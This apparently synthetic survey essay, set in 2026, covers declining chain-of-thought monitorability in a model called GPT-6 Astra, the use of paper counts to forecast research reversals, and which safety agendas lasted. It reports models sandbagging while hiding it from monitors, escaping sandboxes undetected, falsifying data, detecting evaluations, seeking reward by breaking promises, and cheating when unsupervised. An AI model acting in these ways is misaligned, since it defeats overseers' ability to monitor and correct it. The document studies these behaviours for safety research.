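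Some critics wanted a norm that no company should trade monitorability for performance. They thought a small first step would weaken that norm as surely as a large one, so the exact depth did not matter to them. This position is reasonable if competition makes later steps hard to stop. It is stricter than the 2025 paper. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides had signed that paper, including Greenblatt and Pachocki.

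Two days after the first report, OpenAI released the model and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in which it acknowledged a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability and published detailed test results, as the paper had recommended. The card's account of training does not describe the architecture, so OpenAI did not explain its choice of architecture in the way the paper had suggested.

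OpenAI defended the release mainly by arguing that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all customers' use of Astra with tools. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described a seesaw in which models become safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

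The defence has merit, since a well-behaved model gives a monitor less to catch. But developers establish good behaviour largely through tests, and Astra often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one simulated task, compared with 36% for Sol. Astra also wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Monitoring is most valuable when test results are misleading, so good test results cannot fully make up for losing it.

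The argument continued through the autumn. On 6 September Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, predicted that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring would very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, objected on legal grounds that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. OpenAI said it would not let monitoring degrade beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not specify the limit.

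### What the tests of Astra found

Astra's clearest change is in how much it can do without writing anything down. Before the release, AISI gave models competition mathematics problems and required an immediate answer. It then estimated how long a strong student would need for problems that each model got right half the time, which was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used different tasks and reached a similar figure, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

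Astra also wrote less when it did reason. On OpenAI's monitorability tests, most of the gap between Astra and Sol came from shorter and sometimes empty chains of thought. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. It remained in others. In one of these, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave grounds that appeared independent of that opinion. Researchers had found the same kind of omission in GPT-3.5 three years earlier.

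Models' control over their reasoning rose sharply. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. On AISI's version of the test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%. In both sets of tests, models had less control over longer reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's control increased during RL, which had not happened with its earlier models, and was still investigating why. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and "quite confident" that architectural changes were not responsible.

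How much a monitor could still catch depended heavily on the task. In one test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI instructed the models to underperform deliberately and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra deliberately got wrong, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such underperformance reliably. The models' actions offered little help because deliberately wrong answers look much like honest mistakes.

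When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. A monitor of this kind that OpenAI had tailored to the test also caught almost all of the sabotage in a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems.

In another experiment directly relevant to the 2025 argument, OpenAI gave models a secret mathematics problem to solve while they worked on a programming task. The problems were chosen to take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and neither Astra nor Sol could solve them without being detected. When a task needed long reasoning, the reasoning still appeared where a monitor could read it, but fewer tasks now needed it.

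Most of these failures occurred because OpenAI asked for them, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. But merely telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, without asking it to evade the monitor, also reduced the share of attacks that the reasoning-only monitor caught.

AISI found Astra's reasoning compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases than before. Outside users receive summaries of the reasoning, and gaps in these also hindered AISI, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The Stack reported that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicised the institute's findings on Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning and on its control over its reasoning.

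### OpenAI's study of November 2026

On 10 November OpenAI published a broader study of causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), with Pachocki among its senior authors. It examined how pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated training data affect two proxies for monitorability: a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and its control over its chain of thought.

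Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without text. Wang and colleagues measured pretraining by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Under the re-estimated scaling formula, Gopher's loss of 2.000 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4 and Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 to 7.2. RL and model-generated data could increase control over the reasoning. The researchers called both measures imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

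*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity in a base model correlates strongly with greater ability in the finished model to do without written reasoning, and that architectural improvements can add to the effect. This was worse for the monitoring agenda than a single new architecture would have been, because a company can decline to use recurrent depth, but lowering perplexity is the aim of pretraining. A plausible mechanism is that people often leave out the working when they write, so a model that predicts such text well has to get from question to answer in one pass. The correlation alone cannot confirm this, because models with lower perplexity are usually also newer and larger.

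The findings on RL also make the March results less reassuring. More RL had reduced earlier models' control over their reasoning, but it increased Astra's. RL evidently doesn't always affect control in the same way, so developers would need to check each training run.

### The UK institute's report of December 2026

In May 2026, AISI warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode, a forecast based partly on interviews with 25 experts. On 2 December, it published test results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

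*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (iFeng Tech), reported that Astra could solve problems without writing out its reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier. It also reported that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by explicitly instructing models to leave content out, and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

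AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that monitors can also use a model's actions. In one experiment, the monitor saw only the actions of models trying to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm. The rate was 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not disclose, and below 15% for earlier models.

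These percentages exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. Hidden reasoning cannot directly explain the increase, because this monitor never read the reasoning. The experiment is evidence that action monitoring, the usual fallback when reasoning becomes unreadable, is also becoming less effective. AISI still considered monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own.

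### How far monitorability has declined, and how much architecture explains

Monitorability has declined most for tasks short enough for a model to do without writing, and for settings where a model has a reason to control what it writes. AISI's first estimate has risen nearly ninefold, so developers can no longer assume that a model will write out its reasoning when it solves moderately difficult competition mathematics. For long and destructive tasks, a monitor with access to both reasoning and actions still works well in tests. Deliberate underperformance is the most worrying gap, because it undermines the tests that developers use to judge everything else.

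Architecture probably explains part of the rise in reasoning without text. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes have this effect. Astra's gains were especially clear on tasks that need many steps in sequence, as expected from greater depth, and the jump came years before a forecast based on previous models had predicted. But if the difficulty a model can handle rose in proportion to its depth, doubling Sol's depth would have raised its 3.6 minutes only to 7.2, far short of Astra's 30.9. That assumption is crude, since a few more steps might let a model solve many more problems, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the two models' depths compare. Better pretraining could account for much of the rest. OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an unlooped model of the same perplexity to measure how much each factor contributed.

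Architecture is a less likely explanation for the rise in control. OpenAI ruled it out with some confidence, but also found that control rose together with the ability to reason without text, so the two may share a cause. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling its reasoning, which suggests that the problem extends beyond one company's design.

Developers may be able to recover some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for helping a reader predict the model's output. The reward uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. The method strengthens the habit of writing informative reasoning but does not restore the need to write it, so if later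 training weakened the habit, a model like Astra could still do half an hour's mathematics without writing out its reasoning.

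## What paper counts, citations and surveys reveal about reversals

Researchers who extrapolated from earlier models expected Astra's level of unwritten reasoning to arrive years later than it did. Another way to anticipate changes in AI is to count papers and citations or survey researchers. These methods help describe a reversal afterwards, but they have given little advance warning.

### An early-warning test

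Khanbayov and Kurban tried to turn paper counts into a warning. They collected 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 by five leading conferences: ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. They used software to extract topics from titles and authors' keywords, then counted the papers on each topic every year. They flagged a topic if it met four criteria:

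- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its count had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

The thresholds were fixed using data from 2017 to 2021, then applied to the 223 topics that had ten or more papers in 2022. The test was whether a topic's count at least tripled from its 2022 level in any year from 2023 to 2025.

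| | Tripled | Did not triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| All topics | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 223 topics, 30 tripled (13.5%), including 19 of the 71 flagged topics (27%) and 11 of the 152 others (7%). Flagged topics were therefore about twice as likely to triple as topics overall, and unflagged topics about half as likely. But most flagged topics did not triple, so predicting from the flags would have been right about 160 topics (72%), compared with 193 (86.5%) for always answering "no".

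Always answering "no" gives no warning, however, and a missed surge may do more harm than a false alarm. A reader with time to study 71 topics would have caught 19 of the 30 surges by following the flags, and about 10 by picking topics at random. With so few cases, the size of this advantage is uncertain, and the true share of flagged topics that surge could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 38%. Some topics also overlap. For example, Khanbayov and Kurban's ranking lists "diffusion model" and "diffusion models" separately.

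Tripling is also a smaller change than it sounds, because the five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic that kept the same share of the total would have grown 2.3-fold. Two of the false alarms, causal inference and federated learning (training one model on data that stays on many separate devices), each peaked at 2.5 times their 2022 count.

The first criterion is the test's main weakness for detecting reversals, because it admits only new topics and a reversal often revives an old one. The test missed interpretability (which grew 4.4-fold) and generative models (4.8-fold) because both had appeared in the data before 2020. Neural networks in 2011 and reinforcement learning in 2024 would have failed the same criterion.

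Khanbayov and Kurban also applied the criteria to 2025 and found 126 candidates. If the earlier hit rate holds, about 34 of them will triple. One of the strongest signals was "reasoning", which rose from 47 papers in 2024 to 216 in 2025. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so this warning came after the reversal had reached a leading model.

### Changes that the counts hid

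In the same data, a reversal barely changed a method's share of papers. Papers on reinforcement learning (RL) rose from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025, an 8.7-fold increase. The number of papers overall rose 8.1-fold, so RL's share went only from 5.6% to 6.1%. During those years, RL for language went from a refinement of doubtful value for translation systems to a major part of training. Khanbayov and Kurban use RL as their example of smooth growth, in contrast to the sudden rise of language models. The RL label also covers work on robots and games, so researchers could change what they used RL for without much effect on the total number of RL papers.

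More detailed data showed the change. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 13,388 preprints that users of the Hugging Face website had selected since May 2023. In mid-2024, about 25% of the RL papers mentioned RLHF. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, and by mid-2025 RL had become the leading topic. Monthly counts of specific terms can therefore reveal a switch within months, though in this case they did so at about the time R1 made the method famous.

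A falling paper count can also mislead. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared the number of papers on each topic in 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. Offline RL, in which a model learns only from recorded attempts, was among the five topics that declined most. This decline was a poor guide to the prospects of RL in general, which soon afterwards succeeded in reasoning by having models make millions of new attempts.

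Paper counts for language models did surge, but only after GPT-3 had appeared in 2020 and InstructGPT and Chinchilla in early 2022. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword up to 2022, compared with 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The keyword is also less reliable for comparing years because its meaning has shifted. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) examines how researchers kept the term "language model" while changing what they meant by it.

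Gaps in a database can look like trends in research. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, analysed more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences. They found that reasoning and preference alignment had each passed 200 papers a year by 2025, while machine translation and graph networks were flat or declining. Those directions are plausible, but the collection is missing many papers from 2020. It holds only 264 from a group of five conferences that includes NeurIPS, and NeurIPS alone accepted 1,898 that year by Khanbayov and Kurban's count. Many of the paper's curves would therefore rise after 2020 even if research activity had not changed.

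Researchers also move between conferences. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), active language researchers published about 80% of their papers at the ACL family of conferences until 2020, but 63% in 2025. Their share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31%. Someone who counted only papers at language conferences could mistake this move for a loss of interest.

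### Publication lag and company secrecy

Part of the delay comes from the conference calendar. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after the deadlines for the 2023 editions of ICLR and CVPR. Of the five conferences, the next one still open to submissions took place in July 2023, so a paper prompted by ChatGPT could not be counted until more than seven months after the release. Preprints avoid most of this wait, but researchers still need time to do the work.

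Secrecy causes a longer delay, because outsiders cannot write papers about a method they do not know. OpenAI kept o1's recipe secret, and the surge of papers on GRPO came only after DeepSeek published a recipe. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, warn that their data leave out results that companies choose not to disclose. A researcher interviewed by Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, thought the field had become more open "except for those tech companies who share nothing".

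Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, found that collaboration with industry had declined in machine learning papers at leading conferences. Companies may have become more secretive, or they may just need academic partners less. Either way, public papers are a poor guide to the methods that matter most for safety, which are the ones companies already use in unreleased models.

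### How common late recognition is

Citations offer a longer record. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for papers that few people cited for years and many people cited later. They analysed 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences and gave each a score B. To calculate it, they drew a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then added up how far the paper fell below the line in each year between:

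B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. Suppose nobody cites a paper for ten years and then 100 papers cite it in year 10. The line rises by 10 a year, so the gaps are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and B is 450. A paper whose citations rose steadily from 0 to 100 would score 0. A score of 318 was enough to put a paper in the top 1,000.

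Ke and colleagues found that papers' scores for delayed recognition form a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest scorers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. This suggests that specialists may not be the best judges of which of their field's old ideas will be useful elsewhere. Neural networks similarly benefited from work outside their field when researchers trained them on chips made for video games.

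However, a method can be in use long before its original paper is widely cited. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with fewer numbers, has one of the highest scores. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002, but statisticians had used the technique for decades by then.

Citation inflation also exaggerates late recognition. According to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), the total number of citations in science grows by about 5% a year, doubling every 13.6 years, because researchers publish more papers with longer reference lists. A paper that always received the same share of citations would therefore appear to grow more popular. The effect is stronger in AI. The number of papers at the five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied doubled about every 2.7 years, so a method's citations could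 double in that time with no increase in its share of citations.

Citation inflation cannot explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled citations among physics papers, while keeping the real growth in publications, no paper scored above 30, whereas one paper in the actual data scored 1,722.

These results show that late recognition happens, but not that it is likely for any particular paper. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that the chance of an awakening falls rapidly the longer a paper has been deeply asleep. The 22 million papers also exclude the 36% of the original database that nobody had cited.

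### Whether large fields favour established work

Researchers might become worse at noticing new ideas as their field grows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. Across all fields, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year as fields grew. The predicted correlation between one year's ranking and the next rose from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000.

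Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they know, and that too many new ideas compete for attention at once. Field size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

Their most useful finding for early warning is that top papers rise faster in larger fields. A paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000. In a field as large as AI, someone who watches for a slow build-up of citations may therefore see nothing until the change has happened.

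AI researchers have moved quickly to new methods, but many moved to the same one. Gururaja and colleagues found that 21% of papers in the main archive of language research cited GloVe, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, in 2019. Two years later, 46.7% cited BERT, a pretrained transformer from Google. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *SciEvo* that the median citation in research on large language models was to work 2.48 years old, compared with 9.71 years in oral history. This is weak evidence of neglect, because a young topic has little old literature of its own to cite, but it does suggest that few papers on language models draw on older alternatives.

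Studies disagree about whether AI research has narrowed. Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of topics in AI preprints had stopped growing in the years before August 2020, even though the number of papers was rising fast. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research and more influential. Du and colleagues found that variety held steady between 2023 and 2026, with up to 408 new topics a month, and concluded that the field was broadening. However, they measured only the 2–3% of preprints that Hugging Face users had picked out. Their monthly sample also grew from 259 papers to a peak of 923, and a larger sample tends to contain more topics, so the steady figure could hide some narrowing.

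Neither study measured the variety of training methods directly. A thousand papers on different topics may all start from the same kind of pretrained transformer. If that kind of model stopped being the best starting point, the variety of topics would be weak evidence of how many working alternatives researchers had maintained.

### What researchers say about reversals

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Many described a cycle that begins when an important paper appears and researchers rush to apply its method to every available task. When the easy results run out, they turn to the method's flaws and to alternatives, and sometimes find the next method. This helps explain why paper counts lag, since most papers come from the rush that follows the discovery.

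Some interviewees thought the field abandoned alternatives too readily. One said that when a method shows promise, "everything else gets abandoned". Another said that papers that break with the current approach get bad reviews. Funding may have had a similar effect. Senior researchers recalled that the US defence research agency DARPA once supported speculative work without demanding results, but from about 2001 required yearly scores on standard tests. Some blamed this emphasis on scores for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Others credited the tests with ending attachment to elegant methods that performed badly. Both effects are possible, because researchers who drop methods that score badly may also drop good ones that are not ready.

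Interviewees disagreed about which part of the cycle they were in. Most of those who discussed scaling regarded it as the easy exploitation of a known method, while a minority thought it was producing surprising new behaviour. Respondents to the 2022 survey of language researchers had greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale. Interviews and surveys uncover such disagreement better than citations do. They can identify a method whose prospects are in dispute, but they have not shown who will turn out to be right.

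The interviews also have survivorship bias. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only researchers with at least three publications, and they acknowledge that they mostly heard from people who had succeeded and stayed in the field. The sample would not have included someone who left after spending ten years on a method that never worked.

### Popular methods that faded

Researchers have also been too optimistic about methods. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were a leading way of generating images in the late 2010s. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Whenever one network improves, the other's task changes. This can make training unstable, and the generator may settle on a few kinds of image that fool the discriminator.

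Diffusion models learn a simpler task. The training program adds random noise to a real image and asks the network to predict the noise, with the loss

L = ‖added noise − predicted noise‖²

Diffusion models are trained to predict the noise that has been added to an image. The right answer is known for every example and does not change during training. To create an image, the program starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), this training was more stable and easier to scale than GAN training, and diffusion models surpassed GANs in quality and variety soon after an influential version appeared in 2020. Khanbayov and Kurban counted about 128 papers on diffusion models in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025.

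Other methods lost prominence more gradually. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) tracks eight recurring themes through 257,000 AI papers published between 1990 and early 2022. Genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by mutation and selection, were a central theme from 1995 to 2009, declined over the next five years and then dropped out of the results. Expert systems were in decline in every period. In 1995 few people expected them to recover, and by this measure they still had not in 2022. Deep learning, by contrast, was a niche theme in 2010–2014 and central from 2015.

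Six of the eight themes declined or disappeared at some point, and two of those, machine learning and robotics, later returned to a central position. This one-third recovery rate can't be applied to training methods, because the themes are very broad and the software reported only six to nine per period. A theme could vanish while thousands of people still worked on it. Belfiore and colleagues also collected papers by searching for terms that included "machine learning" and "deep learning", which favours methods that later succeeded.

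### Selection bias and the base rate

Histories of reversals have the same bias, because both writers and people who want encouragement look for doubted methods that succeeded. Klinger and colleagues quote a 2017 interview in which the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum looked to the history of backpropagation for inspiration and thought his own work might need another couple of decades. He may be right, but advocates of any neglected method can tell the same story, and many of those methods will never work, so the story doesn't help anyone choose between them.

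There is no proper base rate for reversals, because nobody has listed all the training methods that researchers doubted at a given date and recorded what became of each. The closest substitutes measure other things. Paper counts tripled within three years for 13.5% of Khanbayov and Kurban's topics, but most had never been in disrepute, and a tripled paper count does not mean that leading models use a method. Only 2.3% of the new RL methods that Pan counted reached any of the main software packages, but most of the others were ignored and very recent. A reasonable guess is that a doubted method chosen at random has a chance of a few per cent or less of becoming standard within several years, though nobody has measured this.

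The chance that some reversal will occur is much higher. In the 13 years after the ImageNet result of 2012, language modelling went through three: scaling, RL from human feedback, and RL on written reasoning. If reversals arrive independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in any three years is

1 − e^(−3 × 3/13) ≈ 50%

Counting the replacement of GANs would raise this to 60%. The estimate is very rough because three events in 13 years are compatible with a three-year chance anywhere from 13% to 87%. The events were also not independent, since both uses of RL relied on the large models that scaling had produced.

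Each doubted method has a low chance of being adopted, but there are so many that the field has a high chance of adopting at least one. If 100 methods each had an independent 1% chance of becoming standard within three years, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Safety researchers therefore have good reason to expect another reversal within a few years, but little basis for predicting which method it will involve.

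## Which safety research survived changes of method

In 2018, the machine learning researcher Jon Gauthier warned that safety research built around current training methods may lose its value when those methods change. He thought that both the problems safety researchers studied and the solutions they proposed might depend on the technology of the day. Enough has happened since to check part of his argument and to see how four safety agendas fared.

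### Gauthier's list of assumptions

Gauthier compared AI safety with public health in the 1890s. New York had more than 100,000 horses, and flies from their dung helped to spread typhoid. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove the dung, but cars made that problem irrelevant and created others, such as exhaust fumes. Some problems remained but needed new solutions. Horses and cars both hit pedestrians, but airbags and traffic lights were not based on methods for stopping a runaway horse.

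He then listed nine assumptions that were central to machine learning and said that most of them would probably be obsolete within decades. Judging by public accounts of how developers train leading models, they stand as follows:

| Assumption in 2018 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards | Mostly holds |
| RL, in separate time steps | Holds, and matters far more for language |
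| Training examples come independently from a source that does not change | Holds for pretraining, but in RL the model's own changing outputs are the data |
| An agent chooses from a fixed list of actions | Holds, since a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens |
| The designer specifies what each action does | No longer holds for agents that use a browser or command line |
| Systems learn by following gradients | Holds |
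| A model has a fixed set of parameters | Holds |
| Systems optimise separate tasks or objectives | Partly holds, since one model does many tasks but RL still scores them one at a time |
| Probabilistic inference is the framework for learning | Hard to judge, since models output probabilities but developers seldom describe training in these terms |

Only one of the nine has clearly fallen. This doesn't refute Gauthier, who called his forecast an intuition and allowed decades for it to come true. The split between training and deployment may fall next, if developers let models keep learning after release. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that a prediction about such a model's motives would have to specify a time, because its training would never be finished.

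The list is less useful for judging which safety work was at risk. Pretraining on text, large-scale RL on written reasoning and the growth of models changed AI enormously but left most of the nine assumptions in place. Gauthier also thought that specifying rewards would matter only if at least four of the assumptions held, including the one that no longer holds. Losing that assumption made specifying rewards harder. When an agent can type any command into a computer, its designer cannot foresee all the ways it might raise its score.

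### Theories of idealised agents

Some of the earliest technical safety research, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied mathematical models of perfectly rational agents. A typical question was whether such an agent would let people switch it off. Suppose the agent expects a value of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone shuts it down. It gains 10 by disabling the switch. If the designer adds a bonus of 12 for being shut down, the agent gains 2 by getting itself switched off. If the designer makes the two values equal, the agent has no reason to interfere with the switch, but also no reason to keep it working.

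This agenda assumes that advanced AI will act as though it were maximising a definite objective. The theory makes no claims about neural networks, so their success could not refute it. But language models made it much harder to apply, because nobody writes down a language model's objective in the form that the theory's theorems require. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* argues that this is good luck. Developers give a model examples of good behaviour and rely on it to generalise, which the post says is more likely to succeed than defining good behaviour formally. The post also says that language models learn a great deal about human values before they are capable enough to be very dangerous. One reader objected that neural networks are unusually opaque, and that researchers could analyse a hand-programmed AI much more easily.

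Developers still ask the questions this research raised, such as whether an agent will accept correction and shutdown, but the theorems have had no visible role in how they train models. Some funders still support the theoretical work. According to the discussion below the same post, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving approved up to $160 million to found an organisation called Resolution, which has hired a team to continue research in the spirit of MIRI's. The sum covers the whole organisation, not just this team. The grantmaker responsible said the funder had made a few other grants of this kind during the year and would like to make more. These grants are evidence that informed people expect the work to matter for future AI, perhaps because it depends so little on present methods.

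### Reward misspecification and gridworlds

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, went round in circles hitting them, and never finished the race. It scored about 20% more than human players. The designers had misspecified the reward, since they wanted the boat to win but rewarded it for hitting targets.

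A year later, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built eight gridworlds, small test environments in which an agent moves around a grid of squares. In each, the agent received a reward, while a separate performance score, hidden from the agent, measured what the designers wanted. In one gridworld, the agent lost points for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor was present. Standard RL agents learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent.

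Some safety research assumed that advanced AI would learn by RL from a reward that people specified. For several years this looked doubtful, because the leading language models learned mainly by predicting text. RL on checkable answers then made the assumption true again. A researcher who dropped this work in 2020 because language models did not use RL would have been right about the models of that time, but the reason no longer held by 2025.

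Many of the solutions did not last. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising an agent for side effects, measured by how many situations it could no longer reach after acting. A program can count these situations in a small grid, but nobody can list all the ones that an agent with internet access might reach. Such penalties never became a standard part of language model training. Researchers did keep the gridworlds' distinction between the score an agent receives and a separate measure of what people wanted.

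### Reward-seeking in language models

The boat repeated whatever had scored well, without any concept of a reward. A language model has read about graders and training, so it can work out what would score well and do that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model that considers cheating on a programming test, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. It would lose that reason to refrain if it thought nobody was checking.

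This makes reward-seeking hard to measure, since a model that wants to satisfy its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They could not simply describe the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. Instead they changed what the model believed:

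1. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which the grader wants one thing and the developer's leadership wants the opposite. For example, the grader might reward finishing a task at any cost, while the leadership wants honesty.
2. A language model turned the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. These described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the tested model would have no behaviour to copy.
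3. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two parties' wishes swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The swap matters because a model that learns only what its grader wants may assume that users want the same. In early trials with one party at a time, the researchers could not tell which party a model was trying to please. They tested the improved method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

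They then tested saved versions, or checkpoints, from a run in which OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 with RL for capability and gave it no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
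|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. Across 14 programming tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader more as RL continued. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set the other parties against each other, so RL had done more than make the model easier to influence.

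Training on cheating had a similar effect. The average shift towards the behaviour the grader favoured was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to hack its rewards. But all the main tests used programming tasks, where RL pressure is strongest, and the o3 checkpoints were not the version OpenAI released. Safety training might reduce the effect, but it might also teach a model which behaviour graders favour in safety tests, which would make the problem harder to see.

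In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model that differs from o3 in many ways, but it is still a good reason not to assume that all RL of this kind produces reward-seeking.

### Why RL might spread unwanted traits

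Two groups published mathematical accounts of the process in late 2026. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, recovered the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, from the mathematics of RL. In its simplest form it is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

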